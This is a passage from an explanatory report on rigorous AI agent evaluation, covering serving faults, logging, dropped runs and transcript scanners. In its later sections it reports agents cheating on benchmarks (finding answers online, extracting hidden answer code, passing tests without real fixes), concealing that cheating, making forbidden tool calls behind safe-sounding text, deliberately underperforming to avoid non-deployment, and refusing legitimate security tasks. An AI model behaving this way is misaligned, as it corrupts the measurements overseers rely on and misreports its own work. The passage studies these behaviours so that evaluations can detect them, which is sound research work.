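The way a provider runs a model can affect its output more than rounding does. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the probabilities a little. Providers may also set different limits on *context length*, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and an agent that exceeds the limit may lose its earliest instructions. The *chat template* is the code that joins the system's, user's and model's messages into one text, with markers showing where each begins. If the markers differ from those used in training, the model may behave differently. Two companies offering the same open-weight model could differ on all three, so a report should name the company as well as the model and give these settings where the team knows them.

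Faults in serving can also change a model's answers unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a million-token context. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misdirected. The share of misdirected requests was far smaller on other companies' services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

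From 25 August, a second fault on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third fault was in software that quickly picks out the most probable tokens but sometimes returned completely wrong ones with certain batch sizes. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected other models. While tracing the cause, its engineers revisited a related problem from December 2024, in which some servers had occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to select that token.

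Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company says that the faults were accidents and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but the effect on an outside researcher's data is the same either way. A study of Sonnet 4 that used Anthropic's API on 31 August could have produced different results from the same study on Amazon's service, even though the model's name was the same. Once a conversation reached an affected server, its later messages also tended to go there. A log of the time and service used for each call would at least let researchers find the affected runs later and report the result with and without them.

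### Several runs and an interval

Since researchers usually cannot get the same answer twice, they have to measure how much the answers vary. That means running several trials and giving a range with the result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 83 of 100 independent tasks. The observed rate is 83%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval:

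(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new tasks, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval for the 12 forbidden emails in the invented log runs from about 7% to 20%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but fails when an event is rare. If the office agent had sent no forbidden emails in 100 tasks, the simple formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent would never send one. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 3.7%. These intervals cover only random variation in tasks and answers, and don't account for a model update halfway through, a serving fault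 or a different reporting rule.

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, which may not hold when tasks are repeated. Suppose the hundred runs, 83 of them successful, came from ten tasks run ten times each. Runs of the same task share its wording, files and difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the hundred runs would provide only ten independent results.

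A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the hundred runs give about as much information as 18 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 61% to 94%. For the same number of runs, using more tasks usually gives a more precise average than repeating the same tasks. With that correlation and a success rate of 83%, running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for running 100 tasks five times each.

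Repeated runs are still needed to find out whether an agent does the same thing each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each agent five times on every task. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after they dropped 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. They set the temperature to zero except for the reasoning models, which did not allow it and kept their default settings.

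For each task *t*, they worked out the share of successful runs, p̂ₜ, and then averaged over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Two agents with an average success rate of 80% can therefore differ greatly in consistency. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The measure somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, because some tasks would have the same result every time by luck.

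Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency for all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Across attempts, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rounding and server load probably explain only part of the inconsistency, since the reasoning models were still choosing tokens at random, and on GAIA the agents browsed the web, where pages can change between runs. Running each task only once would not have revealed the inconsistency.

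## What an agent log should hold (2024 to 2026)

A team needs the result of every run to measure an agent's consistency, and it may never be able to recreate runs it didn't save. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents build statistical models of how people play a word game. Their most expensive run lasted more than 70 minutes and cost more than $33 for the agent's work alone. They ran each of 144 combinations of settings once and, because of the cost, left repeats to future work.

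### Why the score and the code are not enough

Published code lets another team start an experiment again, but it doesn't record what happened the first time. Recreating agent runs is also difficult and expensive. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as tasks get longer and models reason more. They conclude that agent runs nobody preserved are, in practice, lost.

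Detailed logs matter because researchers often think of a question only after they have seen agents do something unexpected. If the office group had recorded only whether the agent finished each request, it could not check later whether the agent had tried to email a confidential file. The group would also need a log to know that the mail server crashed in ten runs, because the code shows only what the harness does when the server crashes.

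### The Inspect log, field by field

Inspect is an open-source harness that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in 2024. It writes a log for each evaluation, even one that fails or is interrupted. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole set of test items, each item is a "sample", repeat attempts are "epochs", and the grader is a "scorer". One run is therefore one sample in one epoch.

The log begins with a header about the whole evaluation. UK AISI's *Log Files* advises users to check the status field before analysing anything. An evaluation that stopped halfway also leaves a log, and the runs it finished may be the shorter and easier ones.

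The rest of the header identifies what ran. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the format, lists the task's name, version, source file, and arguments, both as the user gave them and with the defaults filled in. The arguments with defaults are more useful a year later, since a new version of the code can change a default.

Inspect stores the requested model name, the model's settings, and the server's address if it isn't the usual one. It also lists any models with other roles, such as a grader. It records the code's repository and commit, the package versions, and a "dirty" flag, which is true if the working copy had uncommitted changes. When the flag is true, the commit does not fully identify the code that ran. The header also holds the limits on messages, tokens, time and cost for each run. If someone changes a setting through Inspect's controls during the evaluation, Inspect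 logs the new value, the time, the person's name and any reason they gave.

Each run has its own record, with the input, the conversation, the final output, the scores, the token use and the time taken. The record also lists events, which are single steps such as a model call, a tool call or an error. The event for each model call includes the input to that call, so the events can show things that the final conversation does not. If the office agent's scaffold had dropped the rule about confidential files from a long conversation, the events would show at which call the rule was first missing.

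Saving every input takes space because the input to each call usually repeats the whole conversation so far. A run that adds one message at each of N steps stores N(N + 1)/2 messages instead of N, which for 200 steps is 20,100 instead of 200. Inspect now stores each repeated message once and refers back to it. UK AISI reports that this change, together with better compression, has made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks. By default, Inspect still keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A team that wants all of them has to turn on a setting.

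When a run goes wrong, its record includes the error that stopped it or the limit it reached, and any errors from earlier attempts that Inspect retried. If a whole evaluation fails, a retry reuses the completed runs, writes a new log and keeps the old one. When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can store the editor's name and reason.

Token counts need a note on how the software counted them. Masters and colleagues describe a single request to an Anthropic model that came to 260,421 tokens under one convention and 130,213 under another. The difference was in how cached text, which the provider keeps from an earlier call, was counted.

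For the office experiment, a shortened record might look like this:

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Status | success |
| Task and version | office_email, version 3 |
| Requested model | example-model-2026-05-01 |
| Settings | temperature 1, at most 60 messages per run |
| Code | commit 4e1c9a7, no uncommitted changes |
| Packages | inspect_ai 0.3.206, and others |
| Error rule | fail the evaluation if 20% of runs end in an error |
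| Runs planned and completed | 100 and 90 |
| Run 37, main event | the agent tries to email margins.xlsx to an outside address, and the mail tool rejects it as too large |
| Run 37, scores | sent: no; sent or attempted: yes |
| Run 37, tokens | 48,200 in, 3,100 out |
| Run 58, error | mail server closed the connection at step 9 |
| Run 58, scores | none |

The rule for handling errors affects the headline result. By default, Inspect fails the whole evaluation at the first run that ends in an error, so the group had to relax the rule to get past the first crash. Inspect would then leave the ten crashed runs out of the average and report 12 forbidden emails in 90 runs, or 13%. If the option to score runs that end in an error were also on, the grader would find nothing forbidden in the ten crashed runs' outboxes and count them as runs without a violation, giving 12 in 100, or 12%. Both settings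 are reasonable, but readers need to know which one the group used.

Inspect can also export a log's configuration to a file and start the same evaluation from it. This restores the settings, but the user still needs the same code, libraries and model.

### How failed runs disappear

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues copied 50 popular repositories and read the code to see what each one does with a run that fails. They chose projects that had changed within the past year and that themselves calculate a benchmark score, training measure or ranking that a paper might cite. They graded each from 0, meaning that every failure appears alongside the score, to 3, meaning that failures change the headline number. Eleven got a 3, 31 got a 2, nine got a 1 and none got a 0. (These add up to 51 because one repository had two parts with different grades.)

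Some programs score a failed run as zero. Verifiers, a library for training agents, gives a reward of zero when the reward code crashes, so a software fault looks like a bad answer. Other programs drop the run. WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, logs the error and averages the scores of the remaining runs.

Faults in the grader can have the same effect. In MT-Bench, one model grades another's answers. If the grading model's reply doesn't contain a score in the expected format, the code records −1 and later removes every −1 before averaging. If one model's answers often lead to this failure, its average covers fewer questions than other models' averages do, and perhaps easier ones, but the published score doesn't show this.

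Masters and colleagues also traced how four programs would treat a SWE-bench problem that times out in the middle of its tests. Suppose an agent has solved 40 of the other 99 problems. The official code counts the timeout as a failure and reports 40 out of 100. Verifiers tries again and might get 41 out of 100. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, two scaffolds for programming agents, leave the problem out of what they submit, so the result is 40 out of 99. One timeout makes little difference, but if 20 problems timed out and the agent solved 40 of the other 80, the official code would report 40%, and dropping the timeouts would give 50%.

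Inspect received a 1, the best grade any repository got. Masters and colleagues complained that, once a user relaxes the error rule, Inspect leaves failed runs out of the average without counting them by type. The log format does have fields for planned, completed, scored and unscored runs. A reader with the office group's log could therefore see that ten runs were missing, but would have to open them to find out why.

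The audit's main finding is well supported because each claim cites specific lines in a fixed version of the code. However, reading the code doesn't show how often runs fail in practice, so we can't use the audit to estimate how far published scores are wrong. The sample was also chosen deliberately, not at random.

The paper's separate list of 37 discrepancies between reporting rules is weaker. By the paper's own classification, only five compare two ways of scoring the same output, although the abstract presents all 37 as changes to a result when the evidence stays fixed. Thirteen compare results for the same model and workload across different runs or reports, twelve are cases where two programs use the same name for different measures, and seven are contrasts within one program. At least one figure also looks wrong. The list gives a gap of 10.5 points for Falcon-40B on MMLU, but the scores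 in the Hugging Face post it cites are 3.1 points apart.

### What a rollout card adds

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card* with each result. The card contains the full record of the runs, the reporting rules applied to them, and a *drops manifest* for each rule, showing what the analysis under that rule left out.

The record is a folder of plain files that anyone can read without the original software. One file lists the events in order, with their times. Two more list the pieces of work and how they depend on one another, which matters when several agents share a job. A fourth holds labels that people add later, and a fifth lists every change to the record, with the old value, the new value and the person or program responsible. Nobody may delete a row from this fifth file, and reversing a change adds a new row. A manifest at the top gives the format's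 version and a digest of the contents, so a reader can detect later alterations.

The drops manifest is the more original part. It states which fields and runs an analysis read, which runs it excluded, and what information it lost by simplifying. For three of the rules in the office experiment, it might contain the following:

| Reporting rule | Reads | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden emails sent, crashed runs dropped | the outbox at the end of each run | 10 crashed runs, and all failed attempts to send |
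| Sent or attempted, all reported runs | every call to the email tool | the agent's messages, including any refusal |
| Grader reads only the closing message | the agent's last message | every tool call, and the outbox |

A reader who saw the last row would know why that rule found only 4%. Software can write part of the manifest. In ERGON, the open-source training environment that Masters and colleagues use to produce their cards, scoring scripts open the record through a program that logs every field the scripts read. The researchers still have to explain what the omissions mean, for example that failed attempts no longer appear.

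Storage shouldn't usually be an obstacle. The card for τ-bench takes about 180 megabytes for 1,980 runs, or 91 kilobytes per run. The largest published example takes about 4 megabytes per run, and at that rate the office experiment would need about 400 megabytes. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, the card records what is missing and why.

### What saved runs revealed

Masters and colleagues tested the idea by converting records that other teams had published. The result most relevant to safety was in GAP, where 20.6% of the responses with safe text came with a forbidden tool call. A safety test that checked only the text would have passed these responses.

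The percentage applies only to responses whose text was safe, a small part of the 17,420 runs in the GAP card, so it isn't the overall rate of forbidden calls. The public file contains labels for each run but not the full environment behind each tool call, so a reader cannot reconstruct from it what the calls would have done.

The finding is also less new than Masters and colleagues suggest. They describe GAP as a benchmark that reports whether agents refuse in writing, but the GAP paper is titled *Mind the GAP: Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents*, and its public file already included both labels. The case is better evidence for publishing labels for each run, because nobody outside the original team could have made this count without them.

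Three other releases allowed analyses of how agents work:

- In MAESTRO, which tests groups of cooperating agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586.
- In a set of attempts to prove mathematical theorems, all 44 attempts that took one step succeeded, but only 74 of the other 864 did.
- On 20 crossword puzzles, a search that abandoned unpromising branches early scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.32 for a search that did not. It also tried about 29 different actions per puzzle instead of 49.

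Agents take longer on hard problems and also fail at them more often, which could explain the first two results without extra work causing failure. Masters and colleagues make a similar point and treat both results as associations.

They then kept the outputs fixed and changed only the reporting rule. On τ-bench, the choice of grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points. One type of grader checks the final state of the database, and others compare the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence or set, so an agent that solves a customer's problem by an unexpected route can pass the first and fail the others. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers, though their overall scores differed by at most 4.2 points.

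In the SWE-bench Verified comparison, SWE-agent had 50 missing patches and Agentless, a simpler system, had 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. These gaps imply that SWE-agent solved about 23% of all 500 problems and Agentless about 39%. Excluding the missing patches raises SWE-agent's score by about 2.5 points and Agentless's by only about 0.3, so Agentless keeps most of its lead.

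Which rule is fairer depends on why the patches were missing. An agent that ran out of steps has failed the task, but one whose server crashed has not had a proper attempt. Readers can distinguish these cases from a log that records the error or limit for each run, but not from a score sheet that only marks the patch as missing.

All these cases came from unusually good records, because Masters and colleagues picked releases with enough detail to reanalyse. They report that most public releases of agent runs keep only the final outputs. They also had no timings for producing or validating a card, so it is hard to judge how much work a card takes.

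A card also does not prevent selective reporting, as they acknowledge. A team could run 150 tasks and publish a card that accurately describes only the 100 that suit its argument. To catch this, a reader would need to know how many runs the team had planned before it saw any results.

### Disclosing dropped runs and changes during a study

The word-game study by He and colleagues is a useful model here, because it gives both the planned number of runs and the fate of each one that the analysis left out. The team planned 144 runs and analysed 140. The two agents were Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. In half of the runs, the agent had to predict a player's next move. In the other half, it had to write a program that simulated whole games. He and colleagues ran each of these programs 900 or 1,000 times and kept the agent's run only if at least 90% of the simulations obeyed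 the game's rules. Four runs fell short:

| Valid simulations | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 806 of 900 | 89.6% | the program sometimes dealt impossible starting letters |
| 885 of 1,000 | 88.5% | the same fault |
| 361 of 900 | 40.1% | Codex's program skipped a check that players had the letters for their words |
| 1 of 900 | 0.1% | Claude Code's program ignored how many copies of each letter a player had |

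These figures let a reader see the effect of a different threshold. The lowest validity among the runs that He and colleagues kept was 90.2%, so two of the excluded runs missed narrowly. A threshold of 88% would have left 142 runs. The last run is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's own report, because the agent's internal check had given the program a strong score. That run also used the highest reasoning effort and cost $15.37.

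The agents caused these exclusions, unlike the crashed runs in the office experiment. All four came from one condition, in which 36 agents each had to write a program that imitates how players move from one word to the next. Agents in that condition failed to produce a valid simulator 11% of the time, and the average quality of the remaining 32 programs doesn't reflect those failures. He and colleagues state that their statistical conclusions apply only to the 140 valid runs, but someone deciding whether to use such an agent would also want the failure rate.

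He and colleagues also disclose that their prompt changed during the study. Eighteen Codex runs on the prediction task used earlier wording in two parts of the prompt, and all the other runs used the newer wording. The agent had the full training data in those 18 runs, but only half as much in the 18 matching runs with the newer wording. Any difference between the two groups could come from the data or the wording, so the researchers do not treat it as an effect of the data.

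Their main question was whether more reasoning effort helps. Each of the two groups had equal numbers of runs at all three effort levels, so the wording could not favour one level over another. This reasoning is sound unless the new wording changed how much the agent gained from extra effort. The difference in wording also slightly confounds the comparison between Codex and Claude Code on the prediction task, because only Codex runs used the old wording. The commit or task version recorded for each run in an Inspect log could have identified the 18 affected runs if the team had committed the prompt files.

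A third disclosure is how the costs were calculated. The median Claude Code run cost $4.19 and the median Codex run $0.60, but only the first figure came from the provider's accounts. He and colleagues estimated the second at a rate of $6.50 per million tokens. At that rate, $0.60 pays for about 92,000 tokens, which is close to Codex's typical use without cached text, so the estimate seems to leave out cached text. Cached text made up most of Claude Code's bill. If the Codex estimate does omit it, part of the sevenfold difference comes from the accounting. He and colleagues warn that the cost comparison is not controlled, and readers can look for the reason only because they published the rate.

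The office group could disclose its missing runs in a few sentences: "Of 100 planned runs, ten stopped when the simulated mail server crashed, before the agent had tried to send anything. The agent sent a forbidden email in 12 of the other 90, or 13%. If the ten runs had finished, it would have sent one in between 12 and 22 of the 100."

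## Checking results by reading transcripts (2025 and 2026)

The ten crashed runs in the office experiment left errors in the log, but some faults don't. Suppose that in 20 of the 72 runs where the agent did nothing forbidden, the file tool had wrongly shown an empty drive, so the agent never found the confidential file. The grader would correctly find no forbidden email in those 20 outboxes, and the published figure would still be 12 in 100. But the agent had a chance to send the file in only 70 runs, and it sent it in 17% of them. A refusal has the same effect, since an agent that declines to do any office work won't leak any files.

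In a test of ability, broken tools and refusals lower the score because they count as failures, while shortcuts raise it. Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases of both. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On SWE-bench, some agents could look up a bug's fix in the project's later history. A score can also accurately measure what an agent achieved but leave out harm, as when customer-service agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount. Someone has to read the transcripts to find these problems, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal them.

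### What reviewers found

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts. Nine anonymised models attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. In these tasks, an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string called the flag. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

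The team read a sample of failed runs and then wrote programs to count the patterns it had noticed. About 30% of the runs by one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times across 710 attempts. Counting these runs as failures was correct, but UK AISI could not tell whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had never tried.

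Another model, B5, gave a standard refusal in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its runs contained a usage-policy flag. (UK AISI's shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the refusals and the flags to two different agents.) Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped calling tools and wrote long messages in which they declared the task impossible or told the user what to do next. Two models barely used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set reasoning to "high".

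The team's methods did not always agree. A keyword search found B5's refusals, but a second language model, which the team asked to look for refusals and similar statements, almost never flagged B5. This second check covered only 20 of the 71 tasks and counted messages instead of runs, which may explain the difference. The disagreement is a good reason to follow UK AISI's advice to use more than one method.

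In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then used language models to inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face and taken its answers. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 held back answers it had already found because it had been told not to guess. The inspection also showed that one scaffold for τ-bench had given the agent access to data it should not have seen. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that scaffold from their results.

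The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old logs for cheating. In its December 2025 account, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They call it *solution contamination* when the model obtains the answer, and *grader gaming* when the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

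| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI staff confirmed each of these successes by hand, but the search may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. They are also averages over several models. All five SWE-bench runs that passed without a real repair came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1%. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, all 14 models tested on Cybench tried guessing flags, and none guessed correctly.

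Under CAISI's definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI explains in its *Background* that an unintended solution spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood, and puts models that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. CAISI's Cybench instructions had not prohibited online walkthroughs, and CAISI has since added clearer rules to several benchmarks.

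UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, and its figures include failed attempts. Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a figure of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models. This cannot be compared with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successful attempts.

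UK AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI saw no clear trend. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may not conflict, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

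### From a question to a tested scanner

Most teams don't have time to read thousands of long transcripts, so they use a *scanner*, which is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model given written criteria. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for building and using one, and illustrate them with a Cybench evaluation in which agents had done unexpectedly badly.

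1. Decide what the analysis is for. The team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores, so it also had to understand the tasks, tools, prompts and model settings.
2. Put the logs into a database with consistent labels. The team removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some transcripts. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other words.
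4. Turn the general question into one about visible signs. "Can we trust the scores?" became a question about direct and indirect refusals.
5. Build the scanner. A language model read each transcript and chose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading it, so the team clarified its prompt.
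6. Compare the scanner's labels with human labels. A researcher labelled 400 transcripts. Ideally, the people doing this don't know what the scanner decided.
7. Analyse the results with ordinary statistical care, including a baseline for comparison and rates across all the runs.

Step 6 produces two basic measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really show the behaviour, and *recall* is the share of runs with the behaviour that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

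F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The refusal scanner had a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred. However, the paper says the team validated GPT-5 as the scanner and then attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. After seeing these results, the team also reworded its definition of an indirect refusal, then checked the new version against the same validation set. Adjusting a scanner to the transcripts it is tested on can make it look better than it is. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check, whenever possible, on labelled transcripts that were not used to adjust the scanner.

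Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human labellers for more subjective judgements, such as how harmful an answer is, because labellers will often disagree.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds advice from experience. CAISI began with scanners that flagged too much, because its reviewers could discard false alarms but might never see a case the scanner had missed. It combined the verdicts of several models and reread the runs on which they disagreed. Its scanners became much more reliable once they had each task's intended solution to compare with what the agent did.

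### How a scanner's errors change a rate

Suppose the office group wants to know how often the agent pastes the contents of a confidential file into an outside email. The group scans 1,000 runs with a scanner that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 4% of the other runs.

| Runs with the behaviour | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | True rate | Rate the scanner gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
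| 10 | 9 | 40 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 45 | 38 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 270 | 28 | 30% | 29.8% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. When the behaviour is rare, though, the false alarms come from nearly all the runs and outnumber the real cases. At 30%, the misses and the false alarms almost cancel out. If *t* is the true rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other runs that the scanner wrongly flags, then:

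scanner's rate = r × t + f × (1 − t)

The group can turn this round to estimate the true rate:

t = (scanner's rate − f) / (r − f)

For the middle row, this gives (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 5%. The correction is much less useful for rare behaviour, because the group has to estimate *f* from a limited number of human labels. In the top row, an estimate of 3% for *f* would give a corrected rate of 2.2%, and an estimate of 5% would give a rate below zero. Reading all 49 flagged runs would be better, because the group would find nine real cases and could report a rate of at least 0.9%. CAISI arrived at its lower bounds in this way.

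A good precision score doesn't rule out this problem. Validation sets often contain extra examples of rare behaviour, because there would otherwise be too few to test recall. The office group's scanner would have a precision of 96% on a set of 100 runs with the behaviour and 100 without it, but only 18% on the 1,000 runs in the top row. A report should therefore state how the team chose the validation set, and give the recall and the false-alarm rate.

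Errors can also distort comparisons between models. If one model apologises when it refuses and another stops work without saying so, a search for "sorry" will count more refusals from the first, even if both refuse equally often. Dubois and colleagues warn that language models used as scanners can favour outputs from models similar to themselves.

Real scanners can do much worse than the office group's. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for faulty tasks among the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Their manual check found 25. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those and 12 that the manual check had passed, for a total of 35. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have put the share of faulty tasks at 70% instead of 50%.

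### Is log analysis necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues use those 25 tasks as their main example in arguing that nobody can evaluate agents credibly without analysing logs. In nine of the tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 agents solved a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 without these problems.

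These figures imply that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Faulty tasks should produce low scores, but the search also began with tasks that almost every agent failed. Reviewers who look for faults mainly among failures will mostly find faults that lower scores, so removing the faulty tasks will raise the overall score. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, so the corrected score also depends somewhat on who corrects it.

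Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly in long tasks. CAISI's experience supports this. It decided to run its coding tests offline and rewrote its rules only after it had learned from its transcripts which loopholes the agents were using.

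How an agent succeeded seems to matter in tests of ability, because a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that found its answers on the benchmark's own web page will not find them there in real work. The objection that any success should count is stronger when the outcome is itself the harm. A leaked confidential file harms a company however the agent obtained it.

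The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to evaluate the scanner too, and pay for it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a scanner needs to read each run only a few times. The cost can be modest. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long, failed runs for one type of statement. But GPT-5's 12 false alarms show that the objection is partly valid. For now, scanners are better at choosing which transcripts people should read than at doing the reading for them.

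### One model, three time horizons

Even with a perfect scanner, evaluators would still have to decide how to count the runs in which an agent cheated. CAISI suggests that they can discard these runs if they are rare, and should consider marking them as failures if they are common. This choice affected the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol more than anything else did.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected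 answer.

| How METR counted cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because the model never finished those attempts honestly. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long time horizon, so the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

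METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

Transformer points out that the 11.3-hour figure alone would suggest GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that it depended on a decision about cheating. When that decision changes the result this much, a report should give the result under each rule, as METR did, along with its definition of cheating and the number of runs affected.

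### Striking transcripts, rates and controls

Someone who reads hundreds of transcripts will remember the strangest one and may be tempted to base a paper on it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI criticise research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend) for relying too much on such examples. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

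A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But researchers mostly wrote down the most impressive feats and did not ask how often such feats would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace instead recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

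Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid attributing human motives to models without good reason. They do not argue that AI systems can't scheme. Some of the work they review already includes a useful comparison. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right, and it did worse than without that warning.

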